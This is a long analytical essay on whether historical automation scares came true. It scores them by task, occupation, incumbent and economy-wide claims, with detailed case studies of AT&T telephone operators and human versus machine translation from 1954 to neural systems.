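# Which past automation scares came true, and which signs could have told them apart beforehand

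## What an automation scare claims and how to score it

An automation scare is a public warning that a machine will destroy a kind of work. In 1772 the English writer Thomas Mortimer wished never to see a sawmill, because such machines would put thousands of people out of useful work. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) places him near the start of a debate that has tended to return whenever growth slows. Some of the warnings came true, such as those about hand spinners and telephone operators. Others failed, and a few, such as those about typesetters and bank tellers, came true only decades later.

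Knowing how often past automation scares came true would help us judge new ones. This is hard to count because people who disagree about whether a scare "came true" often have different predictions in mind. Much of the confusion arises because machines take over tasks, while official statistics are grouped by occupation. A task is one piece of work, such as connecting a telephone call. A job is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one worker to do, and an occupation is all the jobs of one kind, as classified in the statistics.

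### Four claims

The narrowest warning is the task claim, that a machine will do a particular piece of work. The broader occupation claim is that fewer people will earn a living at that work. When both are true, the result is displacement, which also covers work that passes to customers using a machine. The incumbent claim is that people who hold the job when the machine arrives will end up worse off. Entrants, whom employers would have hired later, may also be harmed, but by missing out on a job rather than losing one. The widest is the economy claim, that there will be too little work overall.

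None of these follows from the one before it. A machine can take over most of a task while the occupation grows, as happened for a time with weavers when cheap cloth found many more buyers. An occupation can shrink without much harm to its workers if employers stop replacing people who retire. Workers can also be harmed when total employment barely falls, as in nineteenth-century British bootmaking. According to research summarised in *The Past and Future of Work* (Schneider and Vipond, 2023), the industry lost about 150,000 jobs and gained about 142,000 as sewing and riveting machines replaced hand sewing. The net loss of 8,000 could make the scare look like a false alarm, even though the bootmakers who lost the old jobs did not move into the new ones.

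For bootmaking, the task claim was true and the incumbent claim looks true, although bootmakers who failed to get the new jobs did not necessarily end up poorer. Whether the occupation claim was true depends on who counts as a bootmaker. The occupation barely shrank if it includes everyone who makes boots, but it collapsed if it includes only those who make them by hand.

The result was different in American coal mining, where employment fell by 46 per cent between 1947 and 1954, according to *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. The losses caused lasting distress in Appalachia, yet national unemployment averaged only about 3 per cent in 1953, at the end of the Korean War. A warning in 1947 that the mines would lose half their workers would have been nearly right, but it would have been wrong to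 infer from those losses that the country was running out of work.

### The scoring rule

A warning can be tested once someone has specified the occupation, the country, the date of the warning, the horizon (the number of years within which the loss should appear) and the measure. Four measures matter most, and they can lead to different conclusions.

Headcount is the number of people in an occupation. Share of employment is that number divided by everyone in work, so it falls if total employment grows while headcount stays the same. The National Commission expected the American labour force to grow by 1.9 per cent a year in the late 1960s. If employment kept pace, an occupation whose headcount stayed the same would have lost about 9 per cent of its share in five years. Pay can also fall while headcount stays the same. Incumbents' later earnings are the only direct test of the incumbent claim,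 but they are the hardest measure to obtain because researchers have to follow the same people from one record to the next. According to Schneider and Vipond, the recent digitisation of old censuses has made this possible for some historical cases.

Many well-known warnings lack one or more of these. In 1963 *Life* magazine photographed a machine tool called the Milwaukee-Matic surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace. The magazine quoted a union official at a plant that had installed one, who said the plant no longer needed 40 per cent of its toolmakers or half its machine operators. Akst's *Automation Anxiety* retells the episode as typical of its time. The warning has an occupation, a country and a date, but the percentages apply to one plant, when 180 of the machines were running nationwide, and nobody gave a year by which toolmakers in general would feel the effect. Without that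 deadline the warning can never be proved wrong, so the fairest treatment is to report what had happened at several dates, say after ten, twenty and forty years, so that neither the alarmist nor the sceptic can choose the end date.

Scoring a scare also requires evidence that somebody gave the warning. In the most popular story in this literature, William Lee asked Queen Elizabeth I in 1589 for a patent on his knitting frame, and she refused because it would make beggars of her subjects. Schneider and Vipond call the story a "frequently-cited anecdote" and describe the Queen's words only as "reputed", citing a modern book. Unless a document from the period turns up, the story is better left out of the count.

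### The economy-wide warnings, 1930 to 1965

Later automation scares borrowed the phrase "technological unemployment" from John Maynard Keynes. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he described it as a new disease that occurs when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects old fears of new technology, quotes the line as a Depression-era alarm, but Keynes went on to call the disease "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He forecast that in a century living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher, and that the working week might fall to fifteen hours.

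Keynes's prediction about hours still has four years to run, but it will almost certainly fail. Mokyr and colleagues cite figures for the industrialised West in which annual hours per worker fell from roughly 2,950 in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998. That is a large drop in the direction Keynes expected, but 1,500 hours is still about 29 hours a week spread over the whole year. His forecast also went further than the trend of his time implied. The American manufacturing week shortened from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930, and if it had kept falling by the same amount each year, it would reach about 21 hours in 2030.

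The labour economist Ewan Clague made a plainer economy claim in 1935, when he wrote that machines would go on displacing workers faster than the economy could reabsorb them. Another government economist, Edna Lonigan, answered in 1939 that unemployment had little to do with machines and blamed a price system that failed to create new jobs. Clague ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics from 1946 to 1965, and the unemployment figures it published in those years went against his claim. But a world war had come in between, and its enormous demand for labour would have hidden much technological unemployment had there been any.

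The next scare began with computers and automatic controls. In 1950 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned of unemployment that would make the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke" (quoted in a history of the debate in The American Interest). After 1953, American unemployment was higher at each business-cycle peak than at the one before. In 1964 a group of 35 intellectuals and activists, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, told President Johnson in an open letter that "cybernation" was breaking the link between jobs and incomes. Their evidence was reasonable. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year for three years, and unemployment had stayed high. Congress created the National Commission that summer to investigate.

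The commission's answer rests on a piece of arithmetic that is still useful. Let *g* be the yearly growth of output, *p* the growth of output per hour, *n* the growth of the labour force and *h* the yearly fall in average hours. Unemployment rises when

*g* < *p* + *n* − *h*.

When output per hour and the number of people who want work both rise, the country has to buy correspondingly more or some people will be out of work. Unemployment can therefore rise because productivity growth (*p*) jumps, as the alarmists believed, or because output growth (*g*) slumps. Productivity growth did rise, from 2 per cent a year in the decades before 1945 to 3.2 per cent after 1947, but much of the increase was in farming. Outside agriculture it rose from 2 to 2.5 per cent. Output growth fell from 5.2 per cent a year in 1947–53 to 2.4 per cent in 1953–60. The commission calculated that output growth 0.4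 of a percentage point higher would have kept unemployment from rising. It concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work" and rejected the idea that the economy was on the verge of a productivity glut.

The government cut taxes, output growth rose above 4.5 per cent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 per cent at the end of 1960 to 4.1 per cent at the end of 1965. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014), it was 3.8 per cent when the report came out in February 1966. It later reached 3.4 per cent, though the Vietnam war contributed to the last part of the fall. If machines had made workers permanently surplus, unemployment would not have fallen so readily when spending picked up, so the alarmists were wrong about the unemployment of 1954 to 1965. The episode is weaker evidence about the longer term, and the commission, whose brief covered ten years, did not claim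 otherwise.

Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research and later a Nobel laureate in economics, made the prediction that people now quote most often against the field. He wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work a man can do". The American Interest dates the sentence to 1956, while AGIRecord, a website that tracks such forecasts, traces it to Simon's *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965). The deadline was therefore 1976 or 1985, and machines could not do all human work by either date.

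Simon's failed prediction, though, was a task claim. He never drew the economy claim from it, and he had explained why in a 1960 essay that Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes at length. In that essay, too, he expected machines to be technically able to perform every human function in an organisation in much less than twenty-five years. But he argued that who does what depends on comparative advantage, meaning where the machine's lead is largest. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic and a hundred times faster than stenographers at dictation, employers will use computers for the arithmetic, and the number of stenographers per thousand employees should rise.

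The economist Robert Heilbroner objected that demand must hit a ceiling, since people could not keep finding uses for ever larger incomes. Simon replied in a letter to *The New York Review of Books* (1966) that economic institutions, not technology, set the level of employment, and that people given a little warning would think of ways to spend the money. He was right about the spending and about employment over the next two decades, but he overestimated income growth. Akst puts Simon's forecast of average family income for 2006 at more than $200,000 in early-2010s dollars, and middle-class incomes stagnated instead.

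### Two readings of the same record

Mokyr and colleagues read this history as mostly reassuring. They argue that predictions of mass technological unemployment were "by and large, wrong" because early machines could replace only a limited range of human activities, and because innovation also created new products and industries, which the economists of the time missed. A displaced weaver's children could become engineers or telegraph operators. They also acknowledge that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity. One series they cite shows English wages in the mid-1850s less than 30 per cent above their level in the 1780s.

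Others emphasise the harm to workers during the adjustment. Schneider and Vipond name the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who wrote *The Technology Trap* (2019), among the scholars who describe technological unemployment that devastated workers in the Industrial Revolution. They also criticise popular accounts for passing too quickly over the adjustment to get to the eventual benefits. Their strongest example is hand spinning, which employed up to a tenth of the British population in 1770. Machines eliminated it, little new work replaced it, and the loss lasted at least into the 1830s.

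Much of this is a difference of emphasis between the economy claim over two centuries and the incumbent claim over one lifetime, and both can be true. The real disagreement is over whether the Industrial Revolution caused large-scale technological unemployment. Mokyr and colleagues hold that it did not. Schneider and Vipond answer that Britain has no national unemployment statistics for the period and that historians of living standards looked mainly at men, whereas most spinners were women. They are right on this point, because finding no mass unemployment in records that left out the largest affected group is weak evidence that there was none. The reassuring reading still holds for the long run, but it is much less secure over the lifetime of a spinner in 1790.

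### Why the famous cases are a biased sample

The spinners also show why counting the hits among well-known scares doesn't give a reliable success rate. An occupation can vanish without leaving a famous warning, particularly if its members were poor, scattered and female, and its loss is then missing from the list of scares that came true. J. H. Clapham, a leading economic historian of the 1920s, wrote that the loss of spinning had been severe only for some widows and others who had lived by it, but Schneider and Vipond find no evidence for his claim that other rural work filled the gap.

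Collections of old fears distort the list in the other direction. Pessimists Archive goes decade by decade from the 1920s to the 2020s, and most of its entries are claims about the whole economy by presidents, professors and magazines. Such claims are easy to quote but have the worst record. Warnings about one trade in one country have done better, but these collections seldom include them.

Timing can also bias the score. Both Mokyr and colleagues and The American Interest observe that alarm about machines rises when the economy is doing badly. A warning issued when unemployment is near its peak will look wrong a few years later, whatever the machines do, because slumps end. But judging a warning as soon as the economy recovers can miss later damage. Public debate about automation died in the late 1960s, and damage to American industry became obvious after the recession of 1973–74, when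 few people were still discussing it. Akst cites a finding that the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 per cent after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66 per cent for those without a high school diploma. Trade, the recession of 2008 and men leaving the labour force all contributed, so the figure does not prove the union official at the Milwaukee-Matic plant right, but it does mean that a verdict on incumbents reached in 1966 came too early.

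Even the most famous protests are poor examples of automation scares. The Luddites, usually cited as workers who feared for their jobs, broke textile machinery between 1811 and 1816. Mokyr and colleagues argue that only the wool-croppers in Yorkshire were clearly trying to slow mechanisation. In Nottingham the quarrel was mainly about wages and working practices, and in Lancashire the machines were a convenient target in a dispute with employers. Collections of past scares also include few machines that never caught on. The first industrial robot, the Unimate, started work at a General Motors plant in 1961, but American manufacturers had plenty of labour available and mostly declined to buy it.

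The National Commission conceded that "no small number of case studies can be conclusive", and that applies to scares as much as to inventions. A handful of cases is too few to estimate the odds that the next warning is right. But if the five entries are fixed beforehand, the cases can show how a particular loss came about and which facts people could have known at the time.

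## How much of the job the machine takes over: telephone operators

A warning about a machine usually starts from one task, so the first check is how much of the job that task makes up. This means listing the job's tasks and estimating the share of working hours spent on those the machine can do. The next check is what work is left, and whether the employer would give it to the same people.

If a machine takes over a share *s* of an occupation's hours, each unit of output needs only 1 − *s* as much labour as before. To keep everyone employed, customers have to buy 1/(1 − *s*) times as much. When *s* is 0.2, that means 25 per cent more, but when *s* is 0.8 it means five times as much. A machine that reads scans perfectly still leaves a radiologist with other work. For American telephone operators *s* was close to 0.8, as their employer's engineers calculated in advance.

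### What the operator did and what the dial replaced

Operators made up about 2 per cent of working American women in 1920, and about 4 per cent of those who were young, white and American-born, according to *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024). Most operators worked for the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), whose regional subsidiaries formed the Bell System.

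Every subscriber's line ran to a switchboard at a local exchange. When a caller wanted a connection, a pilot light came on, and an "A" operator answered and asked for the number. On some switchboards she could connect the two lines directly. More often she passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the destination and completed the connection. At peak times an "A" operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and a "B" operator 800 to 1,000. The "A" operator also timed calls and wrote the billing tickets. Other operators set up long-distance calls, looked up numbers or helped callers whose calls had failed. These details come from *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), a companion paper on AT&T.

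Turning the dial on a telephone sent electrical pulses down the line. The pulses moved a series of selector switches at the exchange until they completed a circuit to the other telephone. Local calls no longer needed the "A" and "B" operators. The switches took over part of their work and callers did the rest, as happened later with elevators when passengers began to press the buttons.

The telephone companies still needed operators for long-distance calls, information, emergencies and subscribers who had not yet moved to dial. These tasks were harder, and the companies gave them to better trained and more experienced women. The switches needed technicians, but nearly all of those were men. Little of the remaining work would therefore go to young women looking for their first job, the group that had filled the old exchanges. In 1920, 69 per cent of the telephone industry's operators were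 white, American-born women aged 16 to 25. By 1940 the figure was 28 per cent.

### What people knew beforehand

In 1917 AT&T's engineering department advised the subsidiaries to adopt automatic switching in large cities with several exchanges and to keep operators in smaller places with only one. The department had compared the two systems on speed, accuracy, cost and customers' opinions, and it expected the machines to reduce the number of operators in large cities by 70 to 80 per cent. AT&T installed its first dial telephones two years later, in Norfolk, Virginia. The projection was internal, but an operator could have made a fair guess at it by counting how many of her colleagues handled only local calls.

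Operators in each city also had some notice. Preparing an exchange typically took two to three years, because the company had to get the regulator's approval, install the equipment, distribute dial telephones and draw up new numbers and directories. Moving the wires from the switchboard to the machines then took a few minutes. Local newspapers nearly always reported the changeover, since subscribers had to know when to start dialling, and articles regularly described the job losses.

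By the end of 1930, about a third of American telephones were already dial telephones. In 1932 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated in *Dial telephone and unemployment* that dial service cut job opportunities for operators by about two-thirds. Eight years later Rose Sullivan, a witness at a congressional hearing, warned that "in a few years" the service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized".

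### One city at a time

The subsidiaries decided for themselves when to convert each exchange, so similar places converted at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross used these differences in timing to separate the effect of the machines from everything else that affected working women between the wars.

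They went through more than 26,000 newspaper pages for changeover dates and added a list from AT&T's archive. They then focused on about 2,850 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because cities of that size usually switched all their subscribers at once. Of these, 261 had changed over by the 1940 census. For each one, they compared the change in young women's work after the changeover with the trend in cities that still had operators. Larger cities tended to get dial first, so the comparison allows trends to differ by city size.

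After a changeover, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell immediately and permanently by 50 to 80 per cent. AT&T's engineers and the Bureau of Labor Statistics had expected a fall of about this size, although the engineers' estimate was for all operators in large cities and this figure is for young women in smaller ones. A slightly different calculation in the companion paper gives smaller falls, roughly 40 per cent for operators aged 25 and under and 30 per cent for older ones. The companion paper also reports that local telephone companies employed more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers, but the increase was far too small to make up for the lost operator jobs.

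Telephone operating accounted for only about 2 per cent of young women's jobs at any one time, but turnover was as high as 40 per cent a year. At that rate, an exchange with 100 operators would hire about 40 women a year and might employ 400 over a decade. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that automation may have closed this way into work for 10 to 15 per cent of women in the most affected generations.

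### The women who already had the job

Historians find it hard to follow women between censuses because most took a new surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross dealt with this by using FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census entries to their relatives' family trees. They traced about 27,500 operators over ten years, from 1920 to 1930 or from 1930 to 1940. Where they could, they compared each operator with working women of similar age, background and family status in the same neighbourhood.

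Ten years later, operators whose city had changed over were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than they would otherwise have been. The job had largely disappeared, but the drop was this small because most operators would have left within a decade anyway. It equals about a third of those who would have stayed.

Women over 25 suffered most. A changeover made them 12 to 14 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later and about 7 points less likely to be working at all. The effects on younger women's employment were smaller and less certain. Among former operators of all ages who were still working, those in converted cities were about 11 points more likely to have changed occupation or industry, and their occupations paid about 5 per cent less.

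That last figure probably leaves out some of the loss. The census did not ask about income until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross assigned each woman the 1940 median pay for women in her occupation. A woman who took a worse-paid job in the same occupation would show no loss. Censuses ten years apart also can't show how long anyone was out of work in between. A 1933 Women's Bureau survey fills part of this gap. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 had jobs elsewhere, but many had spent time unemployed and then earned less.

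According to ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of engineering history, many displaced operators found work on office building switchboards. Switchboard jobs outside the telephone industry did grow, from about 5,700 in 1920 to 41,000 in 1940. But the linked census records show few former exchange operators in these jobs, whether or not their exchange had been automated, so most of the jobs must have gone to other people.

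### The women who would have been hired later

Entrants fared better. After a changeover, the share of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job barely changed, rising by an estimated 0.03 points. That estimate is imprecise, and by the usual statistical standard the data cannot quite rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs.

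The growth in other occupations makes the reassuring reading more convincing. If the would-be operators had spread across other jobs in the usual proportions, the share of young working women in secretarial jobs would have risen by 0.18 percentage points and the share in restaurant work by 0.06. They actually rose by about 0.5 and 0.8 points. Women in their early twenties tended to go into offices, at similar pay, and teenagers into restaurants, at lower pay. The average pay of the occupations that teenagers held fell by about 2 per cent, so some entrants earned a little less even though they found work.

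Feigenbaum and Gross tested six explanations for the steady employment rate. They found no sign in 1940 census data that the labour market had absorbed the women by cutting wages, though the data are too noisy to rule out a change of 10 per cent either way. Young white women's share of jobs in the growing occupations stayed the same, so they did not push other groups out.

Dial created no extra jobs for young women elsewhere in the telephone companies or on private switchboards. It did not make business much more productive either, since it saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone, and telephone charges usually went up after a changeover. If the arrival of electricity or motor vehicles had been raising demand for workers in the same cities at the same time, the number of electricians, mechanics and lorry drivers should have grown, but it did not.

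The remaining possibility was that employers found new uses for women whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the extra secretarial work appeared in local industries that had never employed secretaries or typists before, for example when a doctor hired a stenographer to take notes. In the 2020 working-paper version of their study, Feigenbaum and Gross also report that job advertisements for the growing occupations increased after changeovers. The evidence for this explanation is weaker for restaurant work, where they found no such spread into new industries.

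The recovery also depended on the local economy. In cities hit hardest by the first years of the Great Depression, young women's employment did fall after a changeover. Lost operator jobs were also harder to replace in manufacturing cities, where most of the other jobs were for men. The operators were white women, as AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940, and office work was expanding at the time, so the results may not apply to workers with fewer alternatives.

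### Why the change took ninety years

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the automatic switch in 1889. A few independent telephone companies bought his system early, especially for rural exchanges that struggled to provide operators at night. In AT&T's own trials in the early 1900s, automatic switching saved little money and gave no better service than operators did. The companion paper by Feigenbaum and Gross examines two further obstacles that remained after the equipment improved.

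One obstacle to replacing operators was that AT&T had built the rest of its business around them. They wrote the tickets for the bills and helped callers who did not know how to reach a number. They also understood names, and a telephone number in a large city consisted of an exchange name and four digits. Callers could not enter a name on a dial that had only numbers, so AT&T eventually put letters beside the digits to let them dial a three-character code for the exchange. The company also needed new telephones, directories and accounting methods, and it had to teach the public to dial, partly through short films in cinemas.

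Feigenbaum and Gross show the effect of such links with a simple model. A firm has several activities, and each combines a task of its own (billing, say) with a shared task, here call switching. Automating either task lowers the unit cost of the activity by α/2. Using the same kind of technology for both, whether people or machines, lowers it by a further β because the two fit together. Leaving out a scaling factor, the unit cost is:

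- 1 − β if people do both tasks;
- 1 − α/2 if a machine does only the switching;
- 1 − α − β if machines do both.

When β is greater than α/2, automating the switching alone raises costs, so the firm would not install the machine even if it were free. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.15, for example, the cost is 0.85 with people, 0.90 with automatic switching alone and 0.65 with everything automated. The firm has to change the whole system before it saves anything. Someone listing an occupation's tasks should therefore also note which other work depends on each one, because people may keep doing a task that much other work depends on for decades after a machine can do it.

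The other obstacle was the size of the market. A network with *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about two million for 2,000 subscribers and over a billion for 45,000. As cities grew, calls had to pass through more operators, who had more switchboard positions and exchange names to learn. A 1930 AT&T memorandum predicted that at the current rate of growth the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities. If the cost of manual service rises with the number of possible connections, as assumed in the model, a market ten times as large gains about a hundred times as much from automation.

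The order in which cities changed over fits this account. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, but only 7 per cent of those outside the top 500 did. Cities where more young women already had jobs, which should have made operators harder to find, did not change over any sooner. Across the Bell System, 32 per cent of telephones had dials by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940. The Depression slowed the changeover, and wartime limits on copper use almost stopped it. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in 1978, when the island had about 2,000 inhabitants.

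Conversable Economist raises the possibility that AT&T would have moved faster if it had not been a monopoly. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulators let the company raise its charges to pay for new equipment, which gave it a reason to invest. They add that automation took from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. But state-owned postal organisations ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison is weak evidence of what competition would have done.

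### How the four claims came out

The claim about the task was right. Machines and callers took over connecting local calls everywhere, but the change took 38 years from the hearing where Sullivan expected it to happen within a few years.

The occupation claim was right in each city as soon as the city changed over, but wrong nationally for about thirty years. The telephone industry employed about 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. According to ETHW, AT&T alone had more than 350,000 at the peak in the late 1940s. The two sources may count operators differently, but the overall rise is clear.

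A rough calculation shows why the national number of operators held up. If dial removed two-thirds of the operators wherever it was installed, and 60 per cent of telephones had it by 1940, the number of operators needed per call fell by only 40 per cent nationally, to 0.60 of its earlier level. Americans also made about 54 per cent more calls in 1937 than in 1917. Multiplying 0.60 by 1.54 gives 0.92, which implies a small fall, but the actual number of operators was 13 per cent higher in 1940 than in 1920. The numbers in cities fell earlier, but the national number fell only after the 1940s and is now close to zero. The task-share check predicted what share of its operators a city would lose once dial arrived, but forecasting the national total also required the speed of adoption and the growth in calls.

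The claim about incumbents was right for a minority of operators, mainly those over 25 who would have made a career of the job. Most of the others would have left within ten years anyway. Women entering the workforce lost access to a job that many women their age had taken, but most found other work, some of it at lower pay.

This case does not support the economy claim, because young women's employment held steady in the average city that switched to the machines. It is a limited test, since the machines removed only about 2 per cent of young women's jobs in a city, and at different times in different places. Employment fell in the cities that the Depression hit hardest, which suggests that the same machines would have done more damage if they had arrived everywhere during a slump.

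## When the machine is good enough and cheap enough: translation software

A local telephone call either reaches the right number or does not, so an automatic exchange that worked was as good as an operator at connecting it. Translations vary much more in quality. A machine may produce a text that reads well but is wrong, and a translation good enough for an office memo could be worthless in court. Estimates of how many of a translator's hours software could take over are therefore of little use until someone has decided how good the translation must be.

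The second check compares what a buyer pays for a machine translation of acceptable quality, including the cost of human correction, with what a translator charges. The last step is to find out whether buyers are switching. They may face costs that this comparison leaves out, as the telephone companies did when they kept operators for decades after automatic switches worked.

### What an acceptable page costs

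Boing Boing's *Translators are losing jobs to AI that produces "consistently mediocre results"* (2026) gives typical rates of 15 to 30 US cents a word for human translation and 5 to 15 cents for correcting a machine's draft. Boing Boing is a popular blog and the ranges are wide, but a translator of legal, financial and academic texts describes a similar gap in the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, reporting that agencies cut rates per word by about half when they moved from translation to correction.

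Take 20 cents for translation and 10 cents for correction, and a manual of 10,000 words. A human translation costs $2,000. A corrected machine translation costs $1,000 plus the price of the draft, which is now close to nothing. An uncorrected one is almost free, but the buyer has to live with the mistakes. If *h* is the price of human translation, *m* the price of the machine's draft, *c* the price of correcting it and *L* the loss the buyer expects from the mistakes that remain, the options cost:

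- *h* + *L*(human) for a human translation;
- *m* + *c* + *L*(corrected) for a corrected draft;
- *m* + *L*(raw) for an uncorrected draft.

Suppose correction would remove one serious mistake from the manual. The correction is worth paying for if that mistake would cost the buyer more than $1,000. A mistake in a list of spare parts probably wouldn't cost that much, but one in the instructions for a drug could cost far more.

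AI translation still makes many mistakes when judged by a high standard. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026) describes a study by the Open Knowledge Association, a Swiss non-profit that translates Wikipedia articles with AI. Across 119 articles and ten language pairs, its translators changed 27 per cent of the AI text before publication. Three-quarters of the corrections fixed errors the AI had introduced, and 5 to 6 per cent of the errors changed the meaning. The work took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours an article. The association's founder, who ran the study and has an interest in AI translation working, concluded that nobody should publish such texts unchecked.

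Better drafts don't necessarily take less work to correct. Carol Bereuter, a medical translator whom Colliander quotes, found a text in which the software had changed the symbol for "micro" to "milli", making the dose a thousand times too high. She thinks such errors have become harder to spot because the surrounding sentences now sound natural. If clumsy wording no longer helps a corrector find errors, they have to compare every line with the original.

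### The demonstration of 1954 and the verdict of 1966

On 7 January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. The system had a vocabulary of 250 items and six rules (Hutchins 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). The program used neighbouring words to choose between meanings. The Russian root *ugl-*, for example, can mean "coal" or "angle". A code in the root's dictionary entry made the program check the ending that followed, and a second code, stored with the ending, determined which English word it printed.

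Newspapers quoted Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, as forecasting that machine translation in important fields might be achieved in "five, perhaps three, years". This was a claim about what machines could do, with a deadline of 1959 at the latest, and it failed. Georgetown's linguists had chosen the 1954 sample sentences, most of them about organic chemistry, to suit the rules. Ten years later, systems translating ordinary scientific articles produced English that was harder to read than those samples.

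By then the American government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related research, and its sponsors wanted to know whether to continue. They had a group of experts, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), compare the costs. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), is still one of the clearest examples of the check. An Air Force unit was paying about $36 per 1,000 Russian words for corrected machine translation. Its own translators cost $40 and outside contractors $33. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency that used part-time specialists working at home, charged the equivalent of $21.60. Machine translation was slightly cheaper than the unit's own translators, but it cost two-thirds more than the Service, the cheapest good alternative.

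ALPAC also worked out when uncorrected output would pay. Readers took about twice as long over it, so the saving had to cover their lost time. Per 1,000 Russian words, the saving is

*S* = *C*H − *C*M − *W* × *N* × (*T*M − *T*H),

where *C*H and *C*M are the costs of human and machine translation, *W* is a reader's hourly cost, *N* the number of readers, and *T*M and *T*H the hours each reader needs for the two versions. With the committee's figures, that is 21.60 − 7.63 − 10 × *N* × 0.08, or 13.97 − 0.80*N*. The machine saves about $13 if one person reads the text and starts to lose money at the eighteenth reader. One agency normally made 175 copies of a translation, and if each copy had one reader the machine would have lost about $126 per 1,000 words. Some copies probably went unread, but 18 readers is a low bar.

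Besides being slow to read, raw machine output was harder to understand. In a test on physics texts, its readers were 10 per cent less accurate than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Correcting the output narrowed the gaps to 3 and 13 per cent, but it also used up the saving, as Nelson (1967) pointed out in *Science*.

Human translation was cheap because translators were plentiful. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 on contract and used about 300 in an average month, and some translators accepted $6 per 1,000 words or less. ALPAC was puzzled that anyone wanted to mechanise "a small and already economically depressed industry". Low pay protected translators from the machine, so workers who seem safe because their price is competitive may also be poorly paid.

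The committee correctly thought that good automatic translation was very unlikely to arrive soon, but it did not rule it out in the long run. Its report quotes Victor Yngve, a researcher at MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical but would not guess when. According to *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996), however, the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and left the public with the impression that machine translation was hopeless. People who had heard in 1954 that it was three to five years away, and in 1966 that it was hopeless, had little reason to watch for when it would become cheaper than human translation.

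### Free translation and the jobs that never appeared

Babel Fish, one of the first widely available online translators, opened in 1997. Google Translate followed in 2006, using a statistical method that learned which phrases usually correspond from large collections of translated documents. It became a mobile app in 2010. The output was poor, but it was free and immediate, and most users would never have hired a translator.

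Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month, according to Colliander. ALPAC's staff translators produced about 2,000 words a day, or 440,000 in a working year of 220 days. At that speed, it would take about 27 million full-time translators to match Google's output. Paid translation never existed on that scale, so the volume of machine translation is a bad measure of the work that people have lost.

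Llanos-Paredes and Frey (2025) compared 695 local labour markets in the United States to find out how much paid translation work disappeared. Using local interest in Google Translate as a measure of its use, they found that translator employment after 2010 grew more slowly where use was higher. Places where people use Google Translate more may differ in other ways, so they also used an instrumental variable, which isolates the part of the variation in use that should have no other connection with translators' jobs. They added placebo tests, which repeat the analysis where no effect should appear. They also found falling demand for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German skills across other occupations.

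In an essay on the results, Frey estimates that the country had about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than it would have had without machine translation. The official count for 2023 was 78,300, so by this estimate the occupation would otherwise have been about a third larger. The national figure is less certain than the local pattern. Translators often work for clients in other cities, so comparing places can miss some losses. For example, a translator in Miami may lose her job because a client in Chicago switches to Google Translate. Adding up local effects to get a national total also assumes that work lost in one place did not move to another.

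These were mostly jobs that employers never created, so people trying to enter the occupation were hurt first. The effect appeared in the headcount only as slower growth. Slator, a trade news site, reported 68,200 interpreters and translators in 2016 and an official projection of 80,300 by 2026, a rise of 18 per cent. The Financial Times, however, finds that growth had already become very slow around 2010 and that the number of translators has fallen markedly in the last five years. Someone who warned in 2010 that the occupation would shrink would have looked wrong for about a decade, even though the software was already reducing demand.

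Frey notes that the American translation industry's revenue rose from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, or about 10 per cent. Consumer prices rose more than that, so if the figures are in current dollars, revenue fell after inflation.

### Neural translation from 2016

In late 2016 Google began replacing its statistical translation system with a neural network that processes a whole sentence at once, which made the output much more fluent. Google introduced it for some languages before others, giving researchers a natural experiment. In *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal used data from a large freelance platform to compare translation work affected by the new system with work that was not, much as Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities with and without dial telephones. The number of transactions fell across the platform and for individual translators.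 An earlier version, *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, reports a considerable drop for the languages the new system covered, with a bigger effect on standardised jobs than on creative ones.

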